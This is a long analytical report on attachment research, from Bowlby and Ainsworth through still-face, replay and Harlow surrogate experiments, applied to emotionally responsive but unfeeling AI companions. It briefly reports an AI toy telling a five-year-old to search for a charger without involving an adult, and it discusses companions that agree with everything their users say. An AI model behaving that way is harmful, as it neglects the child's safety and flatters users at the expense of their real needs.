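# What attachment research implies for responsive but unfeeling AI companions

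## Attachment, responsiveness and felt care: the question explained

AI companions are conversational systems that companies build to have an emotional relationship with the user. They come as phone apps, toys and robots. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes them from ordinary AI assistants because they respond empathetically rather than neutrally, have no particular task to finish, and are meant by their makers to form a lasting relationship. De Freitas reports that the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce has more than 660 million users, Character.AI has 28 million active users, and Replika, an app that offers each user an AI friend or partner, has 2.5 million.

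A young child's AI companion may be a soft toy containing an internet-connected voice chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers three popular models, Grem (a plush alien), Bondu (a stuffed dinosaur) and Miko 3 (a robot). A five-year-old in bed might tell such a toy that she is afraid of the dark. Within a second or two, it might answer in a gentle voice that the dark can feel scary, that it is right beside her, and that they could make up a story together. This example is invented, but Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that these toys may tell children that they "love" them, recall earlier conversations and ask about the child's day.

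A parent at the bedside might use the same words, but the toy cannot pick the girl up or look inside the wardrobe. It may also misunderstand her. When that happens, researchers in the University of Cambridge's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards* worry that a child who confides in a toy instead of an adult could get comfort from neither. Even if the toy understands her perfectly, one might still think something is missing because it does not care about her.

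This report's working assumption is that AI companions feel nothing. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) make the same assumption in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, where they write that a conversational agent brings no needs, emotions or vulnerabilities of its own to the exchange. Whether AI systems feel anything is disputed, and attachment research cannot settle it.

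People often use "care" to mean several things at once, but the toy shows that they can occur separately. One is what a caregiver does, above all contingent responsiveness, which means reacting promptly and appropriately to what the other person has just done. Another is felt care, the caregiver's own concern or affection. A third is perceived care, the recipient's impression that the other understands and cares, which can be mistaken in either direction. The fourth is how long the caregiver stays. Psychologists use "commitment" to describe a caregiver's investment in a lasting relationship with one particular child.

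### Bowlby's theory of attachment

An attachment is a lasting bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular person, the attachment figure, for safety and comfort. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby came to the idea through children who had lost that closeness. Ainsworth and Bowlby (1991), in *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development*, recount how his colleague James Robertson observed young children separated from their parents in three institutional settings. The children first protested, then despaired, and then grew detached, especially if the separation lasted more than a week or so. When they went home, they were still attached to their mothers, but the attachment had become anxious.

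Bowlby found no adequate explanation in the psychoanalysis of his day, but he found a better one in ethology, the study of animals in their natural surroundings. Newly hatched birds that had imprinted on a mother showed much the same distress when they lost her, and a strong bond could form without feeding. He proposed that crying, sucking, smiling, clinging and following are inborn behaviours that come to focus on the main caregiver over a baby's first months. He argued that the biological function of attachment is protection, and that it keeps this function throughout life.

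Fraley and Shaver (2000), in *Adult Romantic Attachment*, describe attachment as a control system whose goal is physical or psychological closeness to the caregiver. While the child perceives the attachment figure as near and responsive, she plays, explores and is sociable. If she is ill or frightened, or the figure seems to be becoming unavailable, she tries to restore closeness, with anything from a glance across the room to screaming and clinging, and stops once she succeeds. The attachment figure therefore serves as a safe haven, comforting the child in distress, and as a secure base, giving her the confidence to go off and do things on her own. Opie, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *Practitioner Review*, a survey of the field by 47 researchers and practitioners, stress that secure attachment promotes later independence rather than dependency, contrary to what people who worry about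 spoiling a baby expect.

As Fraley and Shaver describe it, the attachment system responds to perceptions of the caregiver's nearness and responsiveness, and the caregiver's feelings are not a direct input. On that reading, a sufficiently good machine might satisfy it. Bowlby, however, told the World Health Organization in 1951 that a young child needs a warm and continuous relationship with a mother or permanent substitute, and that both of them should enjoy it. He also held that once something has strongly roused a child's attachment behavior, only a specific person can end it completely, usually through close bodily contact. This is a difficulty for the bedside toy whether or not it feels anything.

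### What Ainsworth meant by sensitivity

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who joined Bowlby's London team in 1950, applied the theory by observing families at home. She followed 28 babies in villages near Kampala, Uganda, and later 26 families in Baltimore. Her team visited each Baltimore family every three weeks for most of the baby's first year, for a total of about 72 hours. Mothers who answered crying promptly and fairly consistently in the early months had babies who cried relatively little by the end of the year and were securely attached. How long a mother held her baby mattered less than whether she picked him up when he signaled for it and how she then held him. Babies held this way were also content to be put down again.

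Ainsworth called these mothers sensitive. *Maternal Sensitivity Scales*, her rating instructions for the Baltimore study, breaks sensitivity into four parts: the mother notices the baby's signals, interprets them accurately, responds appropriately, and responds promptly. Observers score her from 1 to 9. Promptness matters because a baby cannot connect a late response, however good, with his own signal, so he misses the sense that he can make things happen.

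This requires much more than contingent responsiveness, so a chatbot may be contingently responsive without it. A machine can easily respond promptly. Noticing a child's signals is harder, since a toy that works by voice alone misses a trembling lip, and responding appropriately is harder still. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two real children, aged five and six, who tied a bow on an AI toy they called Gremmy, put it to bed among their stuffed animals and returned to it all day. When its battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began to search the house. The reply was contingent, but hardly appropriate to the child's needs.

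Ainsworth also distinguished sensitivity from giving a child what he asks for. From about the second year, she wrote, the best response is often a compromise between what he wants and what will make him secure and competent in the long run, and the mother begins to show him that she is "not an instrument of his will". A companion that agrees with everything its user says would rate lower on sensitivity by this standard, even if it loved the user.

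It is less clear whether Ainsworth thought a caregiver has to feel something. She wrote that a mother must be able to empathize with her baby before she can respond sensitively, and that one who understands him accurately but cannot see things from his side may tease him, ignore him or answer in a detached, intellectual way. Yet she also called appropriate and prompt responses, "in the last analysis", the hallmarks of sensitivity. These claims fit together most naturally if empathy is what produces good responses in human beings. An observer would then have little reason to give the same responses a lower score if something other than empathy produced them.

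Ainsworth used a separate scale, acceptance versus rejection, for the balance of a mother's positive and negative feelings about her baby, with love at the top. Raters had to infer these feelings from what the mother said and did, and Ainsworth warned them that a mother may show more affection than she feels. The "pseudo-accepting" mother, for example, gives in to the baby's demands with long-suffering patience while smothering her anger. Ainsworth thought the baby tends to find this compliance unsatisfying. This is the closest case in the scales to care without love, but it is still not very close, because the mother's resentment affects her timing and her handling of the child, whereas an AI companion that feels nothing has no resentment to hide.

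Critics also question whether Ainsworth's idea of sensitivity holds in every culture. *From Uganda to Baltimore to Alexandra Township* reviews these doubts and compares her idea with what anthropologists report about raising children.

### The Strange Situation

Ainsworth and her colleague Barbara Wittig devised a 20-minute laboratory procedure, the Strange Situation, to see how babies relied on their mothers under mild stress. A child of about one year enters an unfamiliar room with toys. A stranger comes in, and the mother twice leaves and returns. Researchers learn most from the reunions. A securely attached child may well cry when the mother leaves, but seeks her out when she returns, takes comfort and goes back to playing.

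Insecure attachment comes in two main forms. Avoidant children seem indifferent when the mother leaves and turn away when she returns. In Baltimore, some of these babies cried a lot at home, and their mothers had often rebuffed them when they wanted contact, so Ainsworth read the indifference as a defense. Resistant children want to be close but cannot settle once they are. Later researchers added disorganized attachment for children who show odd, broken-off behavior, as if they had no workable strategy for getting comfort.

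*The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20,720 parent-child pairs from more than 285 studies, gives worldwide shares of 51.6% secure, 14.7% avoidant, 10.2% resistant and 23.5% disorganized attachment. These shares did not differ between mothers and fathers. Opie and colleagues give a lower figure for disorganized attachment, under 20%. The gap is probably due to the at-risk families in the meta-analysis, since disorganized attachment was more common among children who had been maltreated or whose parent had a psychiatric disorder.

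Close to half of all children fall into the insecure and disorganized classes, so these classes can hardly be illnesses. Opie and colleagues insist that the classes are tools for comparing groups, that they describe a relationship rather than a child, and that nobody should assign them after a few minutes of watching a child in a waiting room. They also reject describing attachments as strong or weak, since what varies is the child's confidence that the other person will be there. So we can't tell from a girl's devotion to her talking dinosaur, however intense, whether she is secure with it.

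### From infants to adults

Bowlby thought attachment lasted "from the cradle to the grave", but research on adults grew rapidly only after Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver published *Romantic love conceptualized as an attachment process* (1987). They argued that the same biological system governs a baby's tie to a parent and an adult's tie to a partner. Adults too feel safer when their partner is nearby and responsive, turn to the partner when ill or threatened, and work and explore more freely with that support. Hazan and Shaver also applied the secure, avoidant and anxious patterns seen in infants to adults. They wrote a short description of each and asked people which one fitted their history in love. The theory links childhood attachment to adult relationships through working models, the expectations about other people that a child builds from repeated experience and later brings to new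 relationships.

Two features of adult attachment theory bear on AI companions. Hazan and Shaver describe anxiously attached adults as worrying that their partner does not really love them or will not want to stay. Adults monitor more than the speed and warmth of replies. They also form beliefs about what the other person feels and intends, and those beliefs can make them secure or miserable. The theory also treats caregiving as a separate system from attachment. A parent looks after a baby, whereas adult partners take turns looking after each other. A companion with no needs cannot really take its turn at being looked after, though it can be made to sound as if it had needs.

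De Freitas, who argues that users' ties to AI companions already qualify as attachments, compares these companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people. In his comparison, AI companions match people in responding to the individual, seeming to empathize and validating feelings, and they surpass people in being constantly available and not judging. He also classes them as "sentient", meaning only that users perceive an inner life in them. The comparison therefore concerns perceived care and leaves open whether AI companions feel any.

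### Responsiveness and felt care as separate variables

Felt care and responsiveness usually occur together, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other. Each can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | Responsive | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt care** | A loving, attentive parent | A mother who holds a still face for an experiment |
| **Little or no felt care** | An AI companion, on the working assumption | A neglectful institution |

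The mother with the still face loves her baby as much as she did a minute earlier, but researchers have asked her to stop reacting. The institution fits its box less neatly. Individual nurses may be fond of the children, but they have too many to look after and their shifts end, so little of either feeling or response reaches any one child. Real caregivers vary by degrees, so the four boxes describe them only approximately.

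Most of the classic evidence comes from the right-hand column. Robertson's separated children, babies facing a blank-faced mother and children in the Romanian orphanages all went without responses, and some were deprived of much else too. Studies like these can show that children need responsiveness, but not that it is enough. Ainsworth's home visits compared more and less responsive mothers, but the responsive mothers may also have been the affectionate ones, and 26 families are too few to separate the effects of responsiveness and affection.

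The question about AI companions, in the left-hand column, is what changes if the responses stay the same but the feeling is gone. Hardly any study of infants has been able to make that comparison. Companions don't make it cleanly either, because they also differ from a parent in having no body and no power to protect, and they may not be around in five years. The bottom row has a more modest comparison, between a responsive machine and nobody at all, which may be the more relevant one for an isolated adult. A companion could be far better than nobody and still far worse than a friend, and much of the public argument about these products comes from people making different comparisons.

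There is little direct evidence on children. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, and Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that only about 5% looked at relationships and attachment. We therefore have to rely on older research for much of the answer, and how much we can infer from it depends on which of the following hypotheses is true.

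### Four hypotheses

1. Responsiveness suffices. If two caregivers respond equally well and stay equally long, the person in their care will do equally well, whatever the caregivers feel. The thermostat model of attachment fits this best.
2. Felt care matters because it keeps caregivers responsive and present. Love gets a parent out of bed at three in the morning, and keeps her at it for eighteen years. If this is right, caregivers' feelings should predict how children fare, but the link should fade once researchers account for what the caregivers do and how long they stay. An AI companion does not tire, so it may not need love for the night shift. Something else would have to keep it in the child's life, and at present that is a company's decision to go on running the service.
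3. Perceived care is what matters. People do better when they believe that someone understands and cares about them, and the belief does its work whether or not it is true. The same message should then comfort less when the reader thinks a machine wrote it. This is more plausible for adults than for young babies, who presumably have no view about whether anyone's affection is sincere.
4. Felt care matters in itself, whatever its effects. Someone whose companion feels nothing lacks something worth having, even if she is as calm, healthy and sociable as her neighbor with a devoted husband.

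The first three are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them. They may be true at some ages and false at others. Responsiveness might be nearly all that matters to a three-month-old baby but not nearly enough for a seventy-year-old widower. The claim that felt care matters in itself is about value, so no measurement of loneliness or attachment could refute it.

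## Infant experiments that interrupt a caregiver's responses

Three-month-olds cannot say whether they feel looked after, so psychologists study what they need from their mothers by changing something in the mother's behavior and filming what the baby does. In the best-known experiment of this kind, now called the still-face procedure, the mother stops reacting to her baby for a minute or two. The American psychologist Edward Tronick and four colleagues introduced it in 1978.

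### The still-face procedure

Li, Woudstra and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of the Still-Face Paradigm on Infant Behavior*, filmed four-month-olds at home in the Netherlands and China. Each baby sat in an infant seat facing one parent, and a mirror let a single camera film both faces. For two minutes the parent played with the baby as usual, but without toys and without picking her up. At a signal from the experimenter, the parent stopped and looked at the baby with a neutral face for one minute, without speaking, touching her or reacting to anything she did. At the next signal, the parent played with her again for another minute. Coders scored how much the baby smiled, looked at the parent and fussed in each phase. Tronick gave each phase three minutes, and many later researchers have used two for the blank face.

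Babies quickly notice the blank face. In Tronick's description, a baby typically greets it with a smile, turns sober when the mother doesn't respond, glances away, then looks back and tries again. After several failures, the baby may turn her face and body away. Tronick thought the baby was caught between contradictory messages, because the mother invites her to play by sitting down facing her but refuses by keeping a blank face.

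Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2009), in *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm*, reviewed this research, which by then included more than 80 studies. They confirmed that babies smile less, look at the adult less and show more distress during the blank face. The effect hardly depended on the baby's sex, the family's level of risk or the length of the phases. When the adult started playing again, babies smiled more than during the blank face but less than at the start, and their distress did not reliably fall.

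Graham, Blissett and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm*, give a sense of how large these changes are. They pooled seven studies of infants of depressed mothers, and the comparison groups in those studies contained 320 infants whose mothers were not depressed. For the comparison infants, the share of time that each behavior took up changed as follows. (Graham and colleagues label the figures *d*, the usual symbol for a standardized effect, but they are differences in percentage of time.)

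| Behavior | Change from first play to still face (95% interval) | Change from first play to reunion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling and other positive behavior | down 14.7 points (11.6 to 17.7) | down 4.9 points (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Looking away | up 15.6 points (4.9 to 26.3) | no clear change |
| Crying and other distress | up 5.2 points (1.5 to 8.9) | up 11.2 points (2.3 to 20.1) |

Babies react to a mother's blank face more by losing their smiles and looking away than by crying. Their distress was still above its starting level in the minute or two after she became warm and responsive again. It was higher then than during the minute or two when her face was blank, although that difference could be chance.

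Babies' responses vary widely around the average, and the sobbing baby in widely shared videos of the procedure is not typical. Li and colleagues scored each baby on a coarse four-point scale and found that under 15% showed the full expected pattern for smiling, a drop followed by a partial recovery. Between 63% and 70% did not fuss at any point, depending on the country and the parent. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry*, which used finer scoring, reported the effect on positive behavior in 68% of infants and the effect on distress in 53%.

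Distress also varies with culture, although babies seem to stop enjoying themselves nearly everywhere. *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants From Uganda* compares infants in the UK, urban Uganda and rural Uganda. Smiling dropped in all three places, but distress rose only in the UK and urban Uganda. Li and colleagues likewise saw distress rise during the blank face in Dutch babies but not in Chinese ones.

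### What the blank face takes away

Over a minute or two, it is roughly true that love doesn't help a baby unless it shows. When the mother stops responding, she still cares as much as before, but her care does nothing visible for the baby. This counts against the idea that a baby can sense affection behind a blank face.

The still-face instruction removes the mother's expression, voice, touch and timing all at once, so the experiment does not show which of them the baby misses. The baby may miss getting replies to what she does, or she may just miss a friendly face, whether or not it responds to her. She may also find it strange that a person who is plainly looking at her does not move. An AI companion might provide some of these things and not others, so it matters which of them the baby needs.

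Touch is part of what babies respond to. In a 1996 study by Martha Peláez-Nogueras and colleagues, one of the seven that Graham and colleagues pooled, babies smiled more and paid more attention when their depressed mothers touched them while keeping a still face. An AI companion that is only a voice on a phone can't provide touch.

Mothers often fail to keep a neutral face, and some look sad or frightened. Their babies tend to be more agitated when this happens. The procedure is therefore a slightly imperfect test of how babies respond to mothers who love them but don't show it, because the babies may see some of their mothers' discomfort at having to ignore them.

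A baby apparently doesn't have to be attached to a person to react when that person's face goes blank. *Universality without uniformity* compared infants in the German city of Münster with Kichwa infants in rural Ecuador, using an experimenter instead of the mother to hold the still face. Three-month-olds in both places looked at the experimenter much less once her face went blank. The drop was 1.0 standard deviations in Münster and 1.78 in Ecuador, both large effects by the usual standards in psychology.

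Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 newborns in a Hungarian maternity ward, the youngest two hours old. The partner was again an experimenter. When her face went blank, the babies looked at her less, and their average crying time rose from 0.4 to 6.7 seconds. When she repeated the procedure about a day later, her blank face upset the babies again, but this time they looked back at her once she resumed talking.

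This evidence is weakened by two other teams' findings of no still-face effect in newborns. In one of those studies, the effect appeared at one month in babies who had received extra skin-to-skin contact, and only at three months in the others. By three months the reaction is well established, and babies show it even to people they have just met. They seem to be reacting to the interruption of the exchange, whoever the other party is. A baby could therefore protest when a responsive machine went silent, even if the baby had no attachment to it.

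### Babies who are used to getting less

A caregiver's face staying blank for two minutes is unusual for most babies. It may be more familiar to babies of depressed mothers, because depressed mothers are on average less sensitive and more withdrawn during these sessions. If babies get used to an unresponsive partner, these babies should be less upset by the blank face.

The psychologist Tiffany Field argued that babies of depressed mothers react differently to the still face. In one variation she asked mothers to act depressed instead of going blank, and the babies whose mothers really were depressed hardly changed their behavior. Other researchers found that babies of depressed mothers were more distressed than other babies, or no different. Graham and colleagues pooled the studies and found no reliable difference between the two groups in how much smiling, looking away or distress changed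 from phase to phase.

The paper's more striking result is that babies of depressed mothers showed more positive behavior while the mother kept her face blank. Graham and colleagues suggest that these babies may be working harder to regain the attention of a mother who often disengages, or soothing themselves. I would not base a theory of coping on this result, because the difference is about one percentage point, or roughly one second of a two-minute phase, and it is the only significant one among 18 comparisons between the two groups.

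There may be other differences that these studies did not detect. For distress, the pooled estimate allows for a gap of a dozen points in either direction, and Graham and colleagues could not include four further studies because they never obtained the data. Still, nothing here suggests that infants who are used to an unresponsive partner stop being distressed by one. These studies also cannot separate the effects of felt care from those of behavior, since depression can affect both.

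### Does the reaction predict attachment?

Mesman and colleagues found that a baby's reaction to her mother's still face slightly predicts how she later behaves in the Strange Situation, as we would expect if the reaction reflects what she has learned to expect from her mother. Babies who smiled more and fussed less during the still face were more likely to be securely attached at one year. Babies with more sensitive mothers also smiled more.

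Hagan's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Assessments (in the Making) of Attachment in the Making*, reviews this work and reports effects of 0.23 standard deviations for positive behavior, from six studies, and 0.24 for distress. Both effects are small. With an effect of 0.23, a randomly chosen secure child would have shown more positive behavior than a randomly chosen insecure child about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

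Later studies have not strengthened the evidence for this link. Hagan describes several that found no connection between smiling at the still face and later attachment. In Hagan's own sample of families under social and economic strain, how babies coped at five months did not predict their attachment a year later.

Some evidence suggests that protest is a good sign. Yato, Tanaka and colleagues followed 231 Japanese children in *Infant Responses to Maternal Still Face at 9 Months Predict Social Abilities* (2010). Those who vocalized more at their mother's blank face at nine months were somewhat more likely to start interactions with her at 18 months. Children who showed more unhappy expressions also tended to start more interactions, but that link just missed statistical significance. Behavior at four months did not predict later social behavior. So a baby's reaction to two minutes of silence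 is a poor guide to the baby's relationship with its mother. We should be just as cautious about what we infer when a child cries because her talking toy's battery has run out.

### A warm mother at the wrong moment

In 1985 the psychologists Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published an experiment that removed a mother's timing but kept her warmth. Mother and baby sat apart and saw and heard each other live on television screens. After the pair had been chatting happily, the experimenters played part of the mother's recording back to the baby. The baby saw the same smiles and heard the same fond voice, and the mother had meant all of it at the time, but her behavior no longer responded to what the baby was doing.

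The babies, who were six to twelve weeks old, looked at the screen less during the replay and seemed puzzled or upset. If the finding is right, even a very young baby needs signs of affection that fit what she has just done.

The original result was fragile. Murray and Trevarthen showed the replay to only a few babies, and always after the live conversation, so the babies may just have been tired or bored. When Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian repeated the experiment in *Are young infants sensitive to interpersonal contingency?* (1998), their two-month-olds did not reliably distinguish the live mother from the recorded one.

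A year later Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues changed the design by switching from live to replay and back to live without a visible break. Their two-month-olds looked and smiled less during the replay and recovered when the live mother returned, which boredom would not explain. In 2004 Kjell Morten Stormark and Hanne Cecilie Braarud also found that babies of two to four months paid less attention to a replayed mother. The samples are small and an earlier replication failed, so it remains doubtful how dependably two-month-olds notice bad timing, but the later successes make it likely that many young babies do.

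If the replay experiments are right, a recording of a devoted mother can fail a baby, even though her love is real, because its timing doesn't depend on what the baby does. A chatbot can respond to what someone does, but we assume here that it feels nothing. The experiments don't show that well-timed responses would be enough without love, because none of them tested responses from a caregiver who felt nothing.

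### Mothers who responded on cue

In *Social interaction shapes babbling* (2003), Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West studied 30 eight-month-olds in play sessions with three ten-minute parts. In the middle part, the experimenter listened for the baby's babbling and told the mother over headphones when to respond by smiling at the baby, moving closer and touching him.

Half of the mothers got this cue right after their own baby babbled. Each mother in the control group got her cues on the schedule of a baby in the other group, so she smiled, approached and touched about as often, but at moments unrelated to her own baby's sounds. Any difference between the groups should come from timing, since both groups showed the same amount of affection and there is no reason to think one group loved their babies more.

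The babies who got well-timed responses began to make more speech-like sounds, with fuller voicing and more consonant-vowel syllables. The change lasted into the final ten minutes, after the cued responses had stopped. The control babies showed no such advance. None of the responses included speech, so the babies were not copying what they heard.

Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, describe a later experiment in which mothers did speak. When nine-month-olds babbled, some mothers answered with a drawn-out vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies shifted toward the kind of sound their mother was making if her answers came in time with their babbling, but not if they heard the same kinds of sound out of step with it.

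The 2003 experiment is relevant here because the mothers did not choose when to respond. A well-timed smile normally comes from a mother who has noticed her baby and is pleased with him, but these mothers smiled when they heard an instruction to, and their smiles still changed the babbling. For this purpose, at least, a response does not have to be spontaneous. The experiment does not show that a response need not be loving, because the experimenters controlled the timing of the smiles but not the mothers' affection. The mothers were with their own babies, and once prompted they probably smiled with real pleasure.

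The outcome being measured also matters, because babbling is a skill, and a baby might learn to make better syllables from a partner who could never calm him down. Terrace and colleagues report a related result, in which nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes had 12 sessions of Mandarin. Babies who met the speakers in person kept their ability to distinguish Mandarin sounds, and babies who got the same speakers on video or audio did not. A recording lacks both contingent responses and a person in the room, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two the babies needed. Unlike experiments with mechanical surrogates, none of these studies replaces the mother with something that has no feelings.

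### Why closer matching is not always better

The evidence so far favors timing, but ordinary mothers don't respond instantly and perfectly every time. Tronick estimated that mothers and babies at play are in matching states, such as both smiling or both looking at the same thing, about 30% of the time or less. They move in and out of these states every few seconds.

Tronick built a theory on this, the Mutual Regulation Model. As Hagan explains it, a baby who repeatedly gets out of step with her mother and then back in learns that bad moments pass and that she can help end them. The harm comes from mismatch that nobody repairs. On this account, the still face upsets the baby because it is a long mismatch that she cannot fix, even by smiling.

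Repaired mismatches between mothers and babies are common, but that does not mean they help babies. To show a benefit, researchers would need to change how often these mismatches happen and follow the babies for months, whereas most of the evidence comes from observing pairs without intervening. Still, a baby can clearly do well without constant matching.

Matching and soothing also seem to be partly separate. Simply Psychology's *Mother-Infant Synchrony* summarizes a study in which 77 mothers and babies went through the still-face procedure. Afterwards, the mothers followed their babies' lead more closely, and the pairs shared positive moods more mutually. But babies in more attuned pairs did not recover from their distress any faster.

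The most direct evidence that perfect coordination is not ideal comes from Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues, in *Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy* (2001). They recorded 88 four-month-olds with their mothers and with a stranger, at home and in a laboratory, and used a computer to time every sound and pause. They measured coordination by how well each partner's rhythm predicted the other's, then assessed the babies' attachment at 12 months using the Strange Situation. Babies with moderate coordination at four months were the most likely to be securely attached, while both looser and tighter coordination were associated with insecure attachment.

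Beebe reads very tight coordination as vigilance. A mother and baby who are uneasy with each other may track each other's every pause. If so, tight coordination is a symptom of trouble, and loosening it would not help. The finding is also specific to attachment. The same team found that tight coordination with the stranger in the laboratory predicted the best scores on a test of the babies' mental development.

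These findings support part of the case against AI companions that answer at once and agree with everything. Secure babies do not have perfectly responsive mothers, so a companion's lack of friction is not by itself an advantage. If Tronick is right, a partner also has to notice when an exchange has gone wrong and help repair it. A companion that agrees with whatever it hears may never find out that it has misunderstood.

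But Jaffe and Beebe measured the rhythm of sounds and silences, and a companion can flatter its user at any tempo. Their result is a correlation in 88 babies, which doesn't justify designing a companion to add delays or pick arguments. It also isn't evidence about an adult who argues with her sister all day and wants an agreeable chat in the evening. The worry is more serious for a young child who does much of her talking to such a companion, because she would get less practice at being misunderstood and sorting it out, though nobody has yet shown how much of that practice she needs.

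## Experiments with machines, dolls and animals as substitute caregivers

The most direct way to find out what a caregiver's feelings contribute is to replace the caregiver with something that has none. Doing this to a human baby for more than a few minutes would be unethical, but psychologists have raised infant monkeys for months with substitutes ranging from a padded block of wood to a live dog.

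### Harlow's cloth mothers

In the 1950s most psychologists believed that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harry Harlow, who ran a primate laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, came to doubt this after taking more than 60 rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and raising them on bottles. The infants clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when anyone changed the pads.

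In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) describes two artificial mothers he built to compare the effects of feeding and touch. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, with a light bulb behind it for warmth. The other was also warm but made of bare wire mesh. Eight newborn monkeys had both figures in their cages. Four got their milk from the cloth figure and four from the wire one. Over 165 days of testing, both groups spent far more time on the cloth figure, and the monkeys fed by the wire figure increasingly turned to the cloth one as they grew.

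The cloth figure also served as a safe haven. When Harlow put a moving toy bear into the cage, the frightened infants went to the cloth figure, whichever figure had fed them. He then tested four of the infants in an unfamiliar room full of interesting objects, for three minutes at a time. If the cloth figure was there, they rushed to clutch it, and after a few sessions they began to leave it to handle an object and then return, as a child does with a secure base. Without it, they often froze in a crouch or ran about screaming, and their distress scores were about twice as high. They clutched a cloth diaper that lay in the room, but it never calmed them, because they had become attached to a particular object and not to softness alone.

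The monkeys did not always have to touch the cloth figure to get comfort from it. Harlow took the figures away after five and a half months, and in later tests he put the cloth one inside a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first but soon explored around the box, and they were only slightly more distressed than when they could hold the figure. A voice on a phone also offers company without touch, but these monkeys had already spent months clinging to the figure.

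Harlow joked that he had engineered "a mother with infinite patience, a mother available twenty-four hours a day". An AI companion could be advertised in the same words, but Harlow's cloth figure did not respond to anything. An infant monkey can therefore become attached to something that neither feels nor responds, and gain real comfort from it, so attachment is a poor test of the care an infant is getting.

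A substitute does not have to look lifelike. One of Harlow's monkeys was born a month early, before the laboratory had made a proper head for its cloth mother, so it lived for 180 days with one whose head was a plain wooden ball. When Harlow later gave it figures with painted faces, it kept turning them around to see the blank side, and eventually pulled the heads off. This was only one animal, but it seems to have preferred the face it knew to the more realistic one.

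### How the monkeys later fared

Harlow at first thought that the cloth figure gave an infant monkey as much security as a real mother, but when he wrote this in 1958 he had watched only two infants with their own mothers. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), he again called the two bonds "essentially the same". He was judging by how infants clung and how quickly they calmed down. As the monkeys grew up, the cloth figure seemed a poorer substitute.

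In *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Sidowski and Lindsley report that natural mothers were significantly better at socializing their young. Monkeys isolated from birth for six months or more had social and sexual problems, which were worse the longer the isolation lasted. Some females raised without mothers grossly abused their own babies.

Many of these monkeys had also grown up without other monkeys to play with, so their problems may not have come from the cloth mother's lack of love alone. In 1962 Harry and Margaret Harlow reported on infants that had cloth mothers but also played with other infants for about 20 minutes a day. Those infants developed fairly normal play and sexual behavior. Sidowski and Lindsley likewise write that some of the laboratory's data made contact between young monkeys look more important than contact with the mother.

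Another infant monkey isn't a devoted caregiver, but it chases, grabs, bites back and runs away, and the cloth figure does none of these things. The isolated monkeys' later problems therefore seem to result more from growing up without a partner who reacts than from growing up without love, although a live playmate differs from a cloth figure in so many ways that we can't be sure. A child with an AI companion usually has parents and classmates too, so the monkeys with playmates are the better comparison, but the isolated monkeys' problems are a reason to worry about a child who has little other company.

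### Moving figures and dogs

William Mason, who had worked with Harlow, tried substitutes that moved. In a study he published with Gershon Berkson in 1975, some infant rhesus monkeys had a still cloth figure and others had a similar one that a motor moved around the cage. Most of the monkeys with still figures developed the habitual body-rocking that is common in isolated monkeys, and those with moving figures did not. The motor ran on its own schedule, so the figure was not responsive, but the infants had to respond to its movements by following it, catching it and getting out of its way.

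A moving cloth figure spared infant monkeys one symptom of isolation, but it did not make the males in one study outgoing. Anderson, McKenney and Mason (1977), in *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness*, tested four- to five-year-old monkeys that had spent their first year with a moving or a still cloth figure. The males raised with moving figures generally held back from social interaction at first.

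Mason's group also gave infant monkeys dogs as companions. *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Mason and Kenney, 1979) compared monkeys raised with dogs to monkeys raised with inanimate figures. All of them lived in outdoor cages with plenty to look at. When researchers showed them colored slides at 18 to 30 months of age, the monkeys raised with dogs looked more often and for longer, and they responded much more to novelty and complexity.

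The dogs made less difference to how well the monkeys solved problems. *Cognitive style* (Capitanio and Mason, 2000) reports four experiments over five years in which the two groups did about equally well on most measures, but the monkeys from the dog group used consistent, identifiable strategies. Earlier work with the same animals had found that the groups also differed in their ability to take part in complex social interactions.

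An infant monkey that lives with a dog can learn that its actions have effects, because the dog responds to them. This may well explain the benefit. But a dog is also warm, playful and alive, and it may be fond of the monkey, so it may provide both responsiveness and felt care, as a mother does. The comparison does suggest that a companion can help an infant without being its parent or a member of its species.

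### A surrogate with a heartbeat button

To isolate the effect of responsiveness, researchers would have to give some infants a responsive machine and others the same machine with its responses switched off. *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors* (Brunelli, Blake and Willits, 2014) describes an experiment at a primate center in California that came close. The researchers built furry cylinders with movable arms and a milk bottle on top. On the responsive version, pressing a felt patch set off a vibrating heartbeat, and biting a pacifier played a friendly call recorded from rhesus mothers. The other version looked identical but had neither response, and it also swung less freely.

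Six newborn monkeys got the responsive version and six got the unresponsive one. After about a month alone with it in an incubator, each infant moved in with another infant from the same group. Observers watched each one for 15 minutes about three times a week until it was around five months old. They found no significant difference between the groups in exploring, clinging, sleeping or anything else they measured.

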